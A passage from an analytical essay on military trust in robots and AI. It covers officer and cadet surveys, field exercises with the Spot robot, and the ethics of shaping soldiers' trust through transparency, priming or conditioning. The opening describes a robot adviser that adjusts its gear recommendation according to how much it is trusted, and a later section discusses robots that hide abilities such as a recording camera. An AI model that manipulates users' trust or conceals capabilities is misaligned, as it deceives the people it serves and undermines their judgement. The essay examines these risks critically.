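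Engineers could also prevent the manipulation directly, by requiring the robot to recommend the gear if and only if its estimate of the threat is above 47%. The robot could still use its estimate of trust to decide when to explain itself or ask a person to take over, but its recommendation would always match its estimate of the threat.

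## What soldiers say and do with robots in surveys and exercises

Many experiments on trust in robots used students or members of the public, who had little to lose if the robot failed. Surveys of officers, field exercises and experience with equipment in service show more about how military people respond. Many are wary of robots that use force without a person's approval. In one exercise, cadets abandoned a robot that slowed them down. But a robot adviser can change military people's minds about a life-and-death decision.

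### How much independence soldiers accept

In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They asked how willing the respondents would be to deploy into combat with four robots, each more independent than the last (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020).

| What the robot does without a person | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it |
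|---|---|
| Nothing, because an operator controls every function | 3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions, under human control | 6% |
| Makes preprogrammed decisions to use force in set areas | About 32% |
| Uses force as a fully autonomous weapon | About 47% |

The last two figures are estimates based on the percentages published for other answers and for each service. In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, 42% of respondents in the navy, 48% in the army and 50% in the air force would refuse to deploy with fully autonomous weapons. That is a large minority rather than the "significant majority" they describe in their conclusion. About 13% of all respondents were fully willing.

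The wording probably influenced some answers. Twenty-seven respondents were reluctant to deploy even with a robot that a person controls completely, although Australian forces already use remote-controlled gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with such a turret.

The cadets worried mainly about how well a robot works. More than 86% called its targeting accuracy an important risk, and 83% said the same of safety. Loss of human control worried 75.5%, but only 59.4% considered it important that nobody might be accountable for the robot's actions. Giving the robot a friendly face would therefore not address these concerns, but honest test results would address much of what worried the cadets.

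Senior American officers had similar concerns. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers each read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong opponent. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision and the number of civilians it killed. Officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

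| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| From the fewest to the most civilian deaths | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From shared human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From strikes to gathering intelligence | +0.07 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Officers' trust did not differ significantly by whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or by whether China or Russia also had it. Appeals to keep up with rivals may therefore do little to raise that trust.

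Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but their average trust in fully autonomous technology was 0.59, slightly above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. It fell to 0.47 for the technology that killed the most civilians. The drop may reflect lower approval more than lower trust. Lee and See define trust as concerning an uncertain outcome, but these officers knew the outcome before they rated the technology. An officer told that a weapon will kill a thousand civilians can expect it to work as described and still refuse to use it.

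### When friendly troops are nearby

Soldiers may also object to uncrewed aircraft that a person controls throughout. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American specialists who call in and direct air strikes from the ground. The specialists preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially when a strike might hit friendly troops, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider*.

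Pilots flew these drones remotely, so the specialists were judging the pilots as well as the machines. During their research, Macdonald and Schneider heard drone pilots described as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops below. The specialists wanted pilots with "skin in the game", a phrase War on the Rocks quotes from the research.

Jon Askonas and Colby Howard replied in War on the Rocks that this picture was wrong and that drone pilots care intensely about protecting troops under attack. They also pointed out that none of the quoted interviewees mentioned any experience with drones.

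A reply from CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, addressed the separate complaint that a drone pilot sees the battlefield as if through a "soda straw". The camera shows a small area in fine detail, while a pilot in a cockpit can look around and see where everyone is. CNAS argued that better drones could solve many of the troops' concerns.

If the camera does make it harder to tell friend from enemy, a preference for crewed aircraft is well-calibrated trust. Macdonald and Schneider (2018) say in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* that they did not try to establish whether the specialists were right, so their survey cannot show whether this preference reflects undertrust.

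Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it. A controller can be equally confident in a drone on two missions but less willing to use it on the riskier one. Suppose a drone hits the wrong place in 2 strikes out of 100 and a crewed aircraft in 1 out of 100. Over empty desert the difference hardly matters, and the controller might take whichever aircraft arrives first. If friendly troops are 200 metres away, using the drone doubles the chance of killing them, so the controller has good reason to wait for the crewed aircraft.

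### One robot dog, two missions

In a summer exercise at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, researchers introduced 357 cadets to the four-legged robot Spot just before a mission. Three-quarters of the cadets had never used a robot in military training. The researchers had only a couple of minutes to explain what Spot could do, and they let the cadets choose whether to use it. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe the exercise in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute.

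Some platoons of cadets had to raid a group of buildings with Spot, a four-legged robot. At first they mostly rolled their eyes, and some never gave Spot an order or kept it only as a backup. Most of the cadets did not trust it enough to use it until near the end, but many eventually sent it ahead to look for the enemy, climb stairs and check dangerous rooms. In one case it walked through an area with a simulated trip mine that would otherwise have caused a casualty.

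Other platoons had to hike through dense woods to attack an enemy vehicle. Some of these cadets were excited at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator. They soon found that the robot was slower than they were, struggled with the terrain and was loud enough to warn the enemy, so they abandoned it.

Segars and Rovira describe the attack as a failure to maintain trust. What the cadets did there also looks like good judgement, because a noisy robot that cannot keep up is a liability on a long approach through woods. The cadets who avoided Spot on the raid may have been the ones who were mistaken, since others found it useful on the same mission. Some first impressions of the robot were too favourable and others too unfavourable, and using it corrected them.

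The 357 cadets decided by platoon whether to use Spot, which makes the comparison less precise than if each had decided individually. At about 40 cadets per platoon, there would have been only around nine platoons, so a few forceful leaders could have produced much of the difference. Galliott and Wyatt also expect leaders to matter, because a platoon is unlikely to trust a robot that its lieutenant would rather leave behind. The Buccino Leadership Institute at Seton Hall University similarly argues that leaders set the culture for who and what soldiers trust.

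Spot's autonomy was also simulated. Cadets gave it spoken orders, such as to crouch behind a tree, and a researcher steered it by remote control as though it had understood. This kept the robot's behaviour consistent, which made the exercise easier to interpret. But a person understands hurried orders better than many robots would, so cadets might have given up sooner on a Spot that had to interpret their orders itself.

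### Advice on whom to save

Cadets can reject a robot that moves too slowly, but moral advice is harder to test. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a field study in which 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

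At the end, each cadet considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would result in about 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million. After the cadets' first choice, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadets made a final choice.

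| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Of these, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

Of the 30 cadets who initially changed their choice, 16 returned to their original choice and 14 ended with a different one. Across the whole group, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and one finished less protective.

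Some cadets said they distrusted the robot on moral questions. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another called the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Yet as a group, the cadets with a robot adviser changed their choices about as often as those with a human one. Soldiers' comments about a robot's moral judgement may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them. Similarly, pilots' trust ratings did not predict their use of automation in the Army's simulator.

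Tossell and colleagues conclude that the robot was as influential as a person, but the groups were small. The margin of error on the difference between 49% and 48% is about 26 percentage points, so either adviser could be considerably more persuasive. The advice also arrived as text in both cases, so the robot's face and voice had little chance to affect the result.

No group chose three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they had longer to think. There was also no comparison group that had just met its adviser, so we can't tell whether the three months mattered. The dilemma has no agreed answer, so a change of mind is not evidence of overtrust. But about half the cadets moved towards accepting more civilian deaths after one written recommendation, which should concern any force that plans to give commanders a robot adviser.

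### Whether experience changes minds

Experience with uncrewed aircraft made little difference in Macdonald and Schneider's survey. Specialists who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, or had directed an armed drone in combat, did not differ significantly from the others in their preferences. Support for drones was slightly higher among those who had used them for an above-average share of their strikes, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.31).

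Contact with the drone pilots may matter more. The specialists had met the crew beforehand 12% of the time for crewed aircraft and 6% of the time for drones. They had talked by phone with 30% of the crewed teams and 13% of the drone teams. Among those with more contact than average, the preference for drones doubled, though this result also fell short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.11). If the effect is real, a phone call before the mission would be an easy way to build trust, and the pilot could also learn where the friendly troops were.

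Fighter pilots at first resisted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) but later changed their view of it. The system can take over an F-16's flight controls without any action by the pilot to stop the aircraft from flying into the ground. Engineers had worked on it since at least 1983. According to slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2021), from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, pilots met it with "fierce resistance" even though it could save their lives.

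*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* reports a survey of 142 pilots, conducted soon after the system was introduced on active-duty F-16s in 2014. The system's first credited rescue in operations was of an F-16 over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. By 2017, the Air Force had confirmed four rescues.

A confirmed rescue is unusually good evidence that a system works when it matters, and stronger than an enthusiastic briefing, because a pilot can see from the flight data that the aircraft was heading for the ground and that the system turned it away. Other pilots can learn from the same data without taking the risk themselves.

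Rescues don't show how often the system takes control when it shouldn't. A pilot flying low on purpose would have good reason to distrust a system that kept pulling the aircraft up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended partly on designers preventing such unneeded interventions. ASASI also credits interviews with pilots, repeated redesign and making the system's workings visible. These efforts took place over the same years as the rescues, so it is hard to say how much the rescues alone contributed.

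Pilots can also tell an unreliable machine from a reliable one when they work with both. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload, but Joseph Lyons said there was no evidence that it reduced their trust in similar drones. He cautioned that other researchers still needed to repeat the experiment. The result is encouraging for plans to have pilots command uncrewed wingmen, because a pilot who stopped trusting every aircraft after one proved unreliable would have to do most of the work alone.

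The Army's drone operators gave good and poor detectors nearly the same trust ratings, but each operator had used only one detector. Trainers could let soldiers compare a good robot and a faulty one on the same afternoon.

Long test programmes can also show how trust changes. Wang and six colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that people's trust varies over time, and so does the amount of trust they need before they will rely on the aircraft.

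### Reliance in wartime

Armed forces already depend on AI software in war, whatever individual soldiers think of it. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps staff to identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received within minutes targeting information that had once taken hours or days.

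This heavy reliance is weak evidence of trust. Staff use the software because their command has adopted it, and a team of 20 cannot check the results by repeating the work of 2,000.

In Ukraine, by contrast, many Western-made drones, particularly those from start-ups, worked poorly or failed outright because of electronic jamming and harsh conditions. A unit that stops using such a drone has judged it correctly. If a survey then found that its soldiers had little trust in the drone, the remedy would be a radio link that resists jamming. Campaigning to restore their confidence instead would put them in danger.

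### Too little trust or too much

To find out whether military people trust machines too little or too much, researchers have to know when the machine was right. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets on a task with known answers. Each cadet looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and identified them as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a nine-country survey in 2022, all of whom were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

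In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. At first sight, the cadets undertrusted the AI far more often than they overtrusted it.

But the 45% is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the cadet switched to it. Judging by the number of trials, they appear to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

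The published counts allow a rough correction. The table assumes that the AI was right in half of the 516 trials and that the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice.

| AI's advice | Times it contradicted the cadet's first answer | Times the cadet switched |
|---|---|---|
| Right | About 59 | 29 (about 49%) |
| Wrong | About 199 | 20 (about 10%) |

On this estimate, the cadets were much more likely to accept good advice than bad, but they still ignored about half the good advice they needed. They showed mild undertrust and fairly good judgement. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the cadets' first answers may have been less accurate in the experiment. If so, they would have needed the AI's help more often and ignored a larger share of it.

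The cadets were also more likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. It is sensible to consider test results in service, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Rank seems to affect trust. In November 2023, Lushenko gave his survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. He reports for the Modern War Institute that they trusted the AI-enabled technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept inaccurate technology, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. But the senior officers were older and had decades of service, so the survey cannot separate the effects of rank, age and experience. West Point cadets were less convinced than civilians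 of a similar age that AI is more accurate than people.

The evidence suggests that military people are more likely to undertrust a new robot than to overtrust it, especially when it uses force or operates near their own troops. Clear cases of undertrust are rarer than complaints about it. The best examples are fighter pilots' early resistance to Auto-GCAS and drone operators' rejection of a reliable landing system. In the other cases, the soldiers may have been right to distrust the robot, or nobody checked whether they were.

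Soldiers seem more likely to overtrust a machine that gives advice than one that moves around in plain view. Cadets in the woods could hear that Spot was too loud and could leave it behind, but an officer looking at a list of recommended targets can't tell which of them is based on an old photograph.

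## When shaping a soldier's trust is wrong

A briefing on where a robot fails gives a soldier reasons to trust it more or less, while a photograph of the robot beside a puppy does not. If both changed the soldier's trust by the same amount, a questionnaire would show no difference between them, so a trust score cannot show whether a method is acceptable. That depends partly on what kind of trust people can place in a machine and partly on how informing people differs from manipulating them.

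### Trusting a robot and relying on it

Lee and See's definition of trust covers machines as well as people. Many philosophers use the word more strictly, to mean reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase that *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) quotes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley.

Annette Baier, who set the terms of this debate in 1986, distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when each fails. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the distinction with a colleague who walks past your door at five to noon every day, which you use as a reminder to go and teach. If the colleague doesn't pass one day, you may be disappointed but have no complaint, whereas you would feel betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't. For Baier, only the promise involves trust, and people can rely on objects but not trust them.

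Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is. Baier thought it was an expectation of goodwill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Hawley denied that motives make the difference. In her account, people trust someone when they believe that person has made a commitment and rely on them to keep it.

A robot seems to fail both tests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the resulting objection that it is a category error to talk of trusting AI, but replies that such talk sometimes seems appropriate. Other writers have proposed that a machine's function gives it obligations of a sort. *Honesty and Its Limits* doubts this. Engineers build a mine detector to find mines, but the detector has not promised anyone that it will find them.

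The strict view also implies, oddly, that a soldier who keeps a thumb on the stop button while watching a robot does not trust it, however confident the soldier feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them.

Some critics of robot armies use the strict view to argue that such armies would lose counter-insurgency wars. An army in such a war needs civilians' trust, and the most important kind of trust rests on the belief that soldiers act from good character. Robots follow rules, sometimes with perverse results, so trusting them in this way would be irrational. If engineers built a robot with real character, it would matter morally as much as a person does, so sending it to war in a person's place would no longer spare anyone from danger.

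Defenders of robots reply that people seldom have, or need, evidence of good character to trust someone. Good character might even be unwelcome in a military robot, because a robot with a conscience could refuse to fire when its unit expected it to. A driver trusts a regular mechanic who is competent and has taken on a job, and feels let down if the mechanic botches it. But the mechanic knows that the driver is depending on the repair. Defenders concede that robots with limited abilities may remain tools, which people trust only in the sense of predicting what they will do.

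In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) apply the distinction to soldiers. In a presentation, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call trust in equipment "thin". A soldier only needs to know what a rifle or vehicle will do in familiar conditions. Training cannot cover every situation in a battle, so trust in comrades has to be "thick", meaning that soldiers know why the others act as they do.

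An autonomous weapon that makes its own plans fits neither category. It may do something new even in a familiar setting, so soldiers will find it hard to develop thin trust in it. It also lacks the human beliefs and desires that soldiers use to understand one another. Roff and Danks therefore expect soldiers to trust such weapons less as autonomy increases, at least in the near future.

They do not rule out trust. A specialist could handle the weapon, much as a dog handler works with a military dog. The weapon could train with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The armed forces could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. These proposals would build trust by giving soldiers knowledge and experience, and none requires the weapon to look or talk like a comrade. A robot that only carries supplies along a known route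 needs only thin trust.

Nguyen argues that people can trust objects, and not only other people, in the full sense of the word. On this account, trusting something means no longer asking whether it will do its job. Climbers who trust a rope stop thinking about its condition, and they feel something stronger than disappointment when it goes bad. Nguyen quotes a sociologist's remark that people at war cannot trust the ground they walk on. They still have to walk on it, but they can no longer think about something else while they do.

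A reliable mine detector would give soldiers back some of that freedom. But a soldier who no longer asks whether the detector works may miss signs that it has failed. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees that people do trust objects, and the title's warning against doing so is sensible for robots too.

In *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, Jai Galliott (2018), one of the researchers who surveyed Australian cadets, argues that engineering is only part of the challenge and suggests looking beyond trust to tolerance. He defines tolerance as a person's resilience to the anxiety and hostility that the prospect of autonomous machines can provoke. Unlike trust in a particular robot, which changes with experience of it, tolerance concerns robots in general and may depend on popular stories or prejudice. The distinction helps identify whether a soldier needs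 a better drone, because the current one crashed yesterday, or information, because a rumour has made them fear all drones.

The idea could also lead a force to record a moral position as intolerance. Its proponents use Theodore Kaczynski, the anti-technology bomber, as their example of extremely low tolerance. But a soldier who thinks no machine should decide to kill also holds a belief about robots in general, and no successful test would change it. The force might then try to train that belief away instead of answering it.

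### When the wrong kind of trust is accurate

If people can only rely on robots, not trust them as they would a person, then designing one to seem like a loyal comrade can mislead soldiers. *Overtrusting robots* notes that humanlike robots encourage a different kind of trust than a robot arm in a car factory does.

One answer is that the mistake can be useful and even lead to accurate expectations. People attribute intentions to AI models anyway, as *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out. A soldier who thinks "Boomer won't let us down" is wrong about why the robot works but may be right about how often it works, which is what matters for most decisions on a patrol.

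This answer holds only while conditions stay familiar. A comrade who comes across a wounded soldier will stop to help without an order. A soldier whose loyalty to a supply robot leads them to expect the same from it may be badly wrong, and a perfect record of deliveries would not have revealed the error.

Trust can also be accurate by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that deserves it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) equates well-grounded trust with calibrated trust and adds that a person can have it without justification. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* goes further and counts trust as warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness caused it.

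Suppose a soldier expects a four-legged robot to succeed 90% of the time because they love dogs. If it does succeed that often, their trust is calibrated. But if a faulty software update cut the robot's success rate to 60%, their love of dogs would still lead them to expect 90%. A soldier who based their trust on the robot's record would at least begin to trust it less.

### What makes influence manipulative

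On one common view, manipulating people means bypassing or subverting their judgement instead of engaging it. The puppy photograph seems to do this. But a trainer can also manipulate soldiers with facts and sound arguments. A trainer who knows that a robot fails in mud might describe only its successes on gravel. Every statement may be true, and the soldiers may reason well from what they hear, but they still lack information they would want.

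*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the most influential account, which treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator considers the proper standards for belief, desire or emotion. On this account, a trainer who uses soldiers' affection for dogs to make them trust a sensor is manipulating them if the trainer thinks affection is a bad reason for that trust, but not if the trainer sincerely thinks it is a good one, even when the picture and the soldiers are the same.

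That seems too generous to the sincere trainer. On a broader account, people manipulate others if they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it gives the others any reason for their new attitude. A laboratory that picked a robot's display purely by trust scores would fit this description, even if nobody there wanted to trick anyone.

Other kinds of manipulation work by pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics such as nagging, peer pressure and making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on someone else's advice. A trainer may legitimately make soldiers doubt themselves by telling them that a detector finds more mines than they do, if this is true and they can see the test results, because they then have good reason for doubt. It is manipulation if the trainer's aim is to stop them arguing and the trainer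 would say it whatever the results were.

In 1999, the persuasive technology researchers Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed more practical rules. They suggested that designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves would not agree to be persuaded of. They also wanted designers to disclose their motives, methods and intended results, except where disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Armed forces could use that exception to withhold a great deal, because they consider most of their goals ethical and keep many of their methods secret.

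A related debate is about when a sociable robot deceives its user. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes deception about the outside world from deception about the robot itself. He does not consider it deception when a robot acts as if it has a feeling, provided it does so consistently, because people also judge one another's feelings by behaviour. He is more worried about a robot that hides an ability, such as one that turns its head away while another camera keeps recording. A military robot that secretly estimated how much each soldier trusted it would be similar.

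Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who objected to the Air Force's plans in 2015, disagree. In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), they argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and that the harm comes from the effects. People may believe that a robot understands or cares about them, and give it tasks it cannot do. Looking at the effects is the more useful test for soldiers. A robot that nods at every order, including those it has misheard, behaves consistently, but a soldier who takes the nod as a sign that it understood can end up in the wrong place when the robot does something else.

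### Four questions for any method

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about any way of changing a soldier's trust:

1. Does it track evidence about the robot?
2. Would it lower trust in a bad robot as readily as it raises trust in a good one?
3. Would it survive disclosure, so that it still worked, and soldiers still accepted it, once they knew how it worked and why the trainer used it?
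4. Can the soldier resist it?

Probability theory gives the question about evidence an exact meaning. A cue is evidence only if it is more likely when the robot is about to succeed than when it is about to fail, or less likely. The rule for updating is

odds of success after the cue = odds before × (chance of the cue if the robot will succeed ÷ chance of the cue if it will fail).

Suppose a robot succeeds on 90% of runs, so the odds of success are 9 to 1. Its display shows a warning before 60% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. After a warning, the odds are 9 × (0.10 ÷ 0.60) = 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance of success. With no warning, the odds are 9 × (0.90 ÷ 0.40) = 20.25 to 1, or about 95%. The display gives soldiers a reason to trust the robot less on some runs and more on others.

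If the robot gives a friendly bark before every run, the bark is equally likely before a success or a failure. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance of success stays at 90%. Any increase in soldiers' trust after the bark is unwarranted.

The table applies the questions to five methods.

| Method | Tracks evidence? | Lowers trust in a bad robot? | Survives disclosure? | Can the soldier resist? |
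|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency display | Yes, if it is faithful | Yes | Yes | Yes, given time to think |
| Doglike body | Only about how the robot moves | No | Partly | Partly |
| Team-building script | No | No | Unknown | Only if it is optional |
| Priming | Only if the remarks are representative | Only if the trainer chooses complaints | Doubtful if one-sided | Yes, as experience builds up |
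| Evaluative conditioning | No | Only if the trainer chooses unpleasant pictures | Doubtful | Hardly, if it works unnoticed |

**A transparency display** does best, but only if it is faithful and complete. An unfaithful explanation is no better than a confident voice, and a designer could manipulate soldiers with a faithful display by leaving out the uncertain parts. Disclosure doesn't undermine an honest display, which works better when soldiers know what each symbol means.

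**A doglike body** is harder to judge because legs are useful. They let a robot climb stairs, so a soldier who sees them learns something true about what it can do. But the affection people feel for the shape is not evidence about the robot's sensors. Disclosure does little to change that affection, since everyone already knows that Spot is a machine. The reason for choosing the shape therefore matters. An army that buys a four-legged robot to search buildings has not manipulated anyone. If it chose that robot over an equally good tracked one because people respond warmly to dogs, it would be using that warmth to get compliance.

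In the Air Force's Trust Project, a robot followed a team-building script, holding a social and emotional conversation before the work began. Rivers and colleagues distinguished the technical abilities that make a machine trustworthy from the social impressions it gives, which earlier researchers had called "depth" and "surface" cues. They argued that researchers had concentrated on depth cues and could no longer ignore surface cues. They concluded that social skills could help machines "gain acceptance as reliable and trustworthy partners".

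Talking with a robot does not make it more reliable. The script would have presented the robot the same way if its advice had been worthless, so it does not reflect evidence, and it has no way to lower trust. But the conversation also seemed to help people feel able to cope with stress, which is a reasonable goal for an army. A trainer could keep that benefit and remove much of the objection by telling soldiers beforehand that the conversation is meant to help them stay calm and is not evidence of the robot's accuracy. Nobody has tested whether the conversation would still help if soldiers were told this.

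**Priming** can pass or fail depending on how the trainer selects users' remarks. In the MIT experiment, each primed group received genuine but one-sided remarks. Almost any system has some satisfied users, so a trainer who looks for praise will find it whether the system is good or bad. The ratio in the formula is then close to 1. Soldiers who knew about the selection would have good reason to ignore the remarks. A random sample of users' opinions would pass and would probably count as a briefing.

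The complaints seem to have helped the gamers, which may tempt a trainer to mislead soldiers for a good cause. But soldiers who found out might take the next warning less seriously, even if it was about a real fault.

Evaluative conditioning is the clearest case of shaping trust wrongly. The trainer chooses whether to pair the robot with puppies or cockroaches, and neither has anything to do with how the robot performs. If the method works only when people do not notice the pairings, soldiers cannot meaningfully agree to it or argue with it. The evidence that it works at all is weak, which makes it less dangerous, but using it would still be disrespectful to soldiers.

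No single question settles whether a method is wrong. Instructors may need to keep a robot's planned failure secret until it happens in an exercise, which is acceptable if they explain it afterwards and soldiers can see the point. A drill that rewards soldiers for accepting correct alerts and rejecting false ones bases their trust on evidence, but it aims to train a response too fast to resist. The question about evidence matters most for safety, because soldiers whose trust isn't based on evidence may keep trusting a robot that has stopped working. The questions about disclosure and resistance are mainly about respect, and they would matter even if the robot never failed.

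### Consent under command

American soldiers are volunteers, and enlisting is a kind of consent. They agree to obey lawful orders, train hard and risk their lives. But they do not approve each exercise in advance, and they cannot leave one the way a research participant can leave an experiment.

People who volunteer to fight presumably accept training that makes survival more likely, including drills that override fear. They are much less likely to agree to let the army mislead them about their equipment. Accepting the risks of service makes sense only if commanders are honest about what the equipment can do. Conscripts, whom many countries still call up, have not agreed even to the training.

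Soldiers have more protection when they take part in research. Department of Defense Instruction 3216.02 sets the rules for human research that the Pentagon conducts or funds. Generally, an ethics board reviews the study, and participants give informed consent and may withdraw. Officers and sergeants must not influence their subordinates' decision to take part and must stay away while researchers recruit their troops. If a study carries more than minimal risk and the researchers recruit soldiers in a group, an independent ombudsman attends to check that nobody feels forced to take part.

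Routine training falls outside these rules because its purpose is to prepare soldiers, not to produce general knowledge. An army could therefore show 60,000 soldiers pictures of a robot beside puppies without asking for their consent, even though researchers testing the method on 60 soldiers beforehand would need a board's approval and each soldier's signed consent.

The usual justification for not applying research safeguards to training is that research is uncertain, while training uses methods that already work. That is reasonable for map reading, but not for methods of shaping trust, most of which have not been shown to work on soldiers. An army that put an unproven method straight into training would in effect be running an experiment without the safeguards.

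Armed forces have faced a similar problem with drugs. During the 1991 Gulf War, American regulators let the military give troops pyridostigmine bromide without informed consent to protect them against nerve gas, a use the regulators had not approved. In 1998 Congress decided that only the president could waive consent in such cases. The Air Force asked pilots to sign a consent form before they took dextroamphetamine, a stimulant, on long missions. According to the form, taking the drug was voluntary, but a commander might judge a pilot who declined it unfit to fly a particular mission. A pilot whose career depends on flying may not feel free to refuse.

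Armies routinely override soldiers' wishes for the soldiers' own good, and most people accept this. In *Paternalism, Consent, and the Use of Experimental Drugs in the Military* (2008), the ethicists Jessica Wolfendale and Steve Clarke argued that two well-known objections to giving troops experimental drugs without consent fail unless one rejects military paternalism as a whole. The same reasoning might seem to permit conditioning soldiers to trust a robot that would protect them.

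But paternalism justifies a measure only if the measure benefits the soldier and no more respectful alternative would work as well. *Enhanced Warfighters* (2013), by Maxwell Mehlman, Patrick Lin and Keith Abney, includes necessity among its tests for military enhancements. Conditioning is unlikely to pass that test while an army can still explain how the robot works and let soldiers try it. Soldiers who have been secretly conditioned also can't report side effects or complain to a doctor, as they could after taking a pill, because they don't know that anything was done to them.

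### González and the "trust engineers"

The anthropologist Roberto González has made the best-known criticism of this research. In *The Pentagon Wants Human Soldiers to Trust Their Robot Comrades* (2024), González describes military psychologists as "trust engineers" whose job is to find ways of "rewiring human attitudes toward machines". González argues that Pentagon leaders place an almost superstitious trust in autonomous systems and treat soldiers' doubts as a technical problem.

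Some of the evidence comes from people who favour shaping soldiers' trust. González quotes Courtney Soboleski, a data scientist at the military contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who called for "a rewiring of military culture" so that soldiers would trust machines as instinctively as they trust each other. Soboleski's commentary, *The Social Science of Soldier Machine Teaming* (C4ISRNET, 2018), describes the problem of adding a machine to a team as "psychological" and asks how many successful exchanges it takes to reach "a trust tipping point". That question leaves out failed exchanges. A soldier who reached the tipping point and stopped checking the machine would be poorly prepared for its first failure.

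González also suggests that the phrase "human-machine teaming" may have helped to defuse criticism of autonomous weapons. It spread through Pentagon statements after the summer of 2015, when thousands of people, including Stephen Hawking, signed an open letter calling for a ban on the weapons. In an earlier excerpt from the same book, González argues that officials make the machines seem inevitable, so that people learn to live with them instead of asking whether they are a good idea. Research on soldiers' trust can add to this impression, because a study of how to make soldiers accept a robot leaves out the possibility that they should not have it.

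The most serious charge is González's comparison of shaping soldiers' trust with training people to kill. González writes that military trainers have developed simple techniques to overcome soldiers' deep aversion to taking life, and asks whether similar techniques might one day persuade soldiers to trust robots "unquestioningly".

The historical part of this comparison is weak because the claim that armies trained away soldiers' reluctance to fire rests largely on S. L. A. Marshall's doubtful figures. No published method for shaping trust in robots comes close to producing unquestioning trust, and many have small or inconsistent effects. But González is asking about what might become possible, and we can ask whether an army should use such a method without proof that it already has one.

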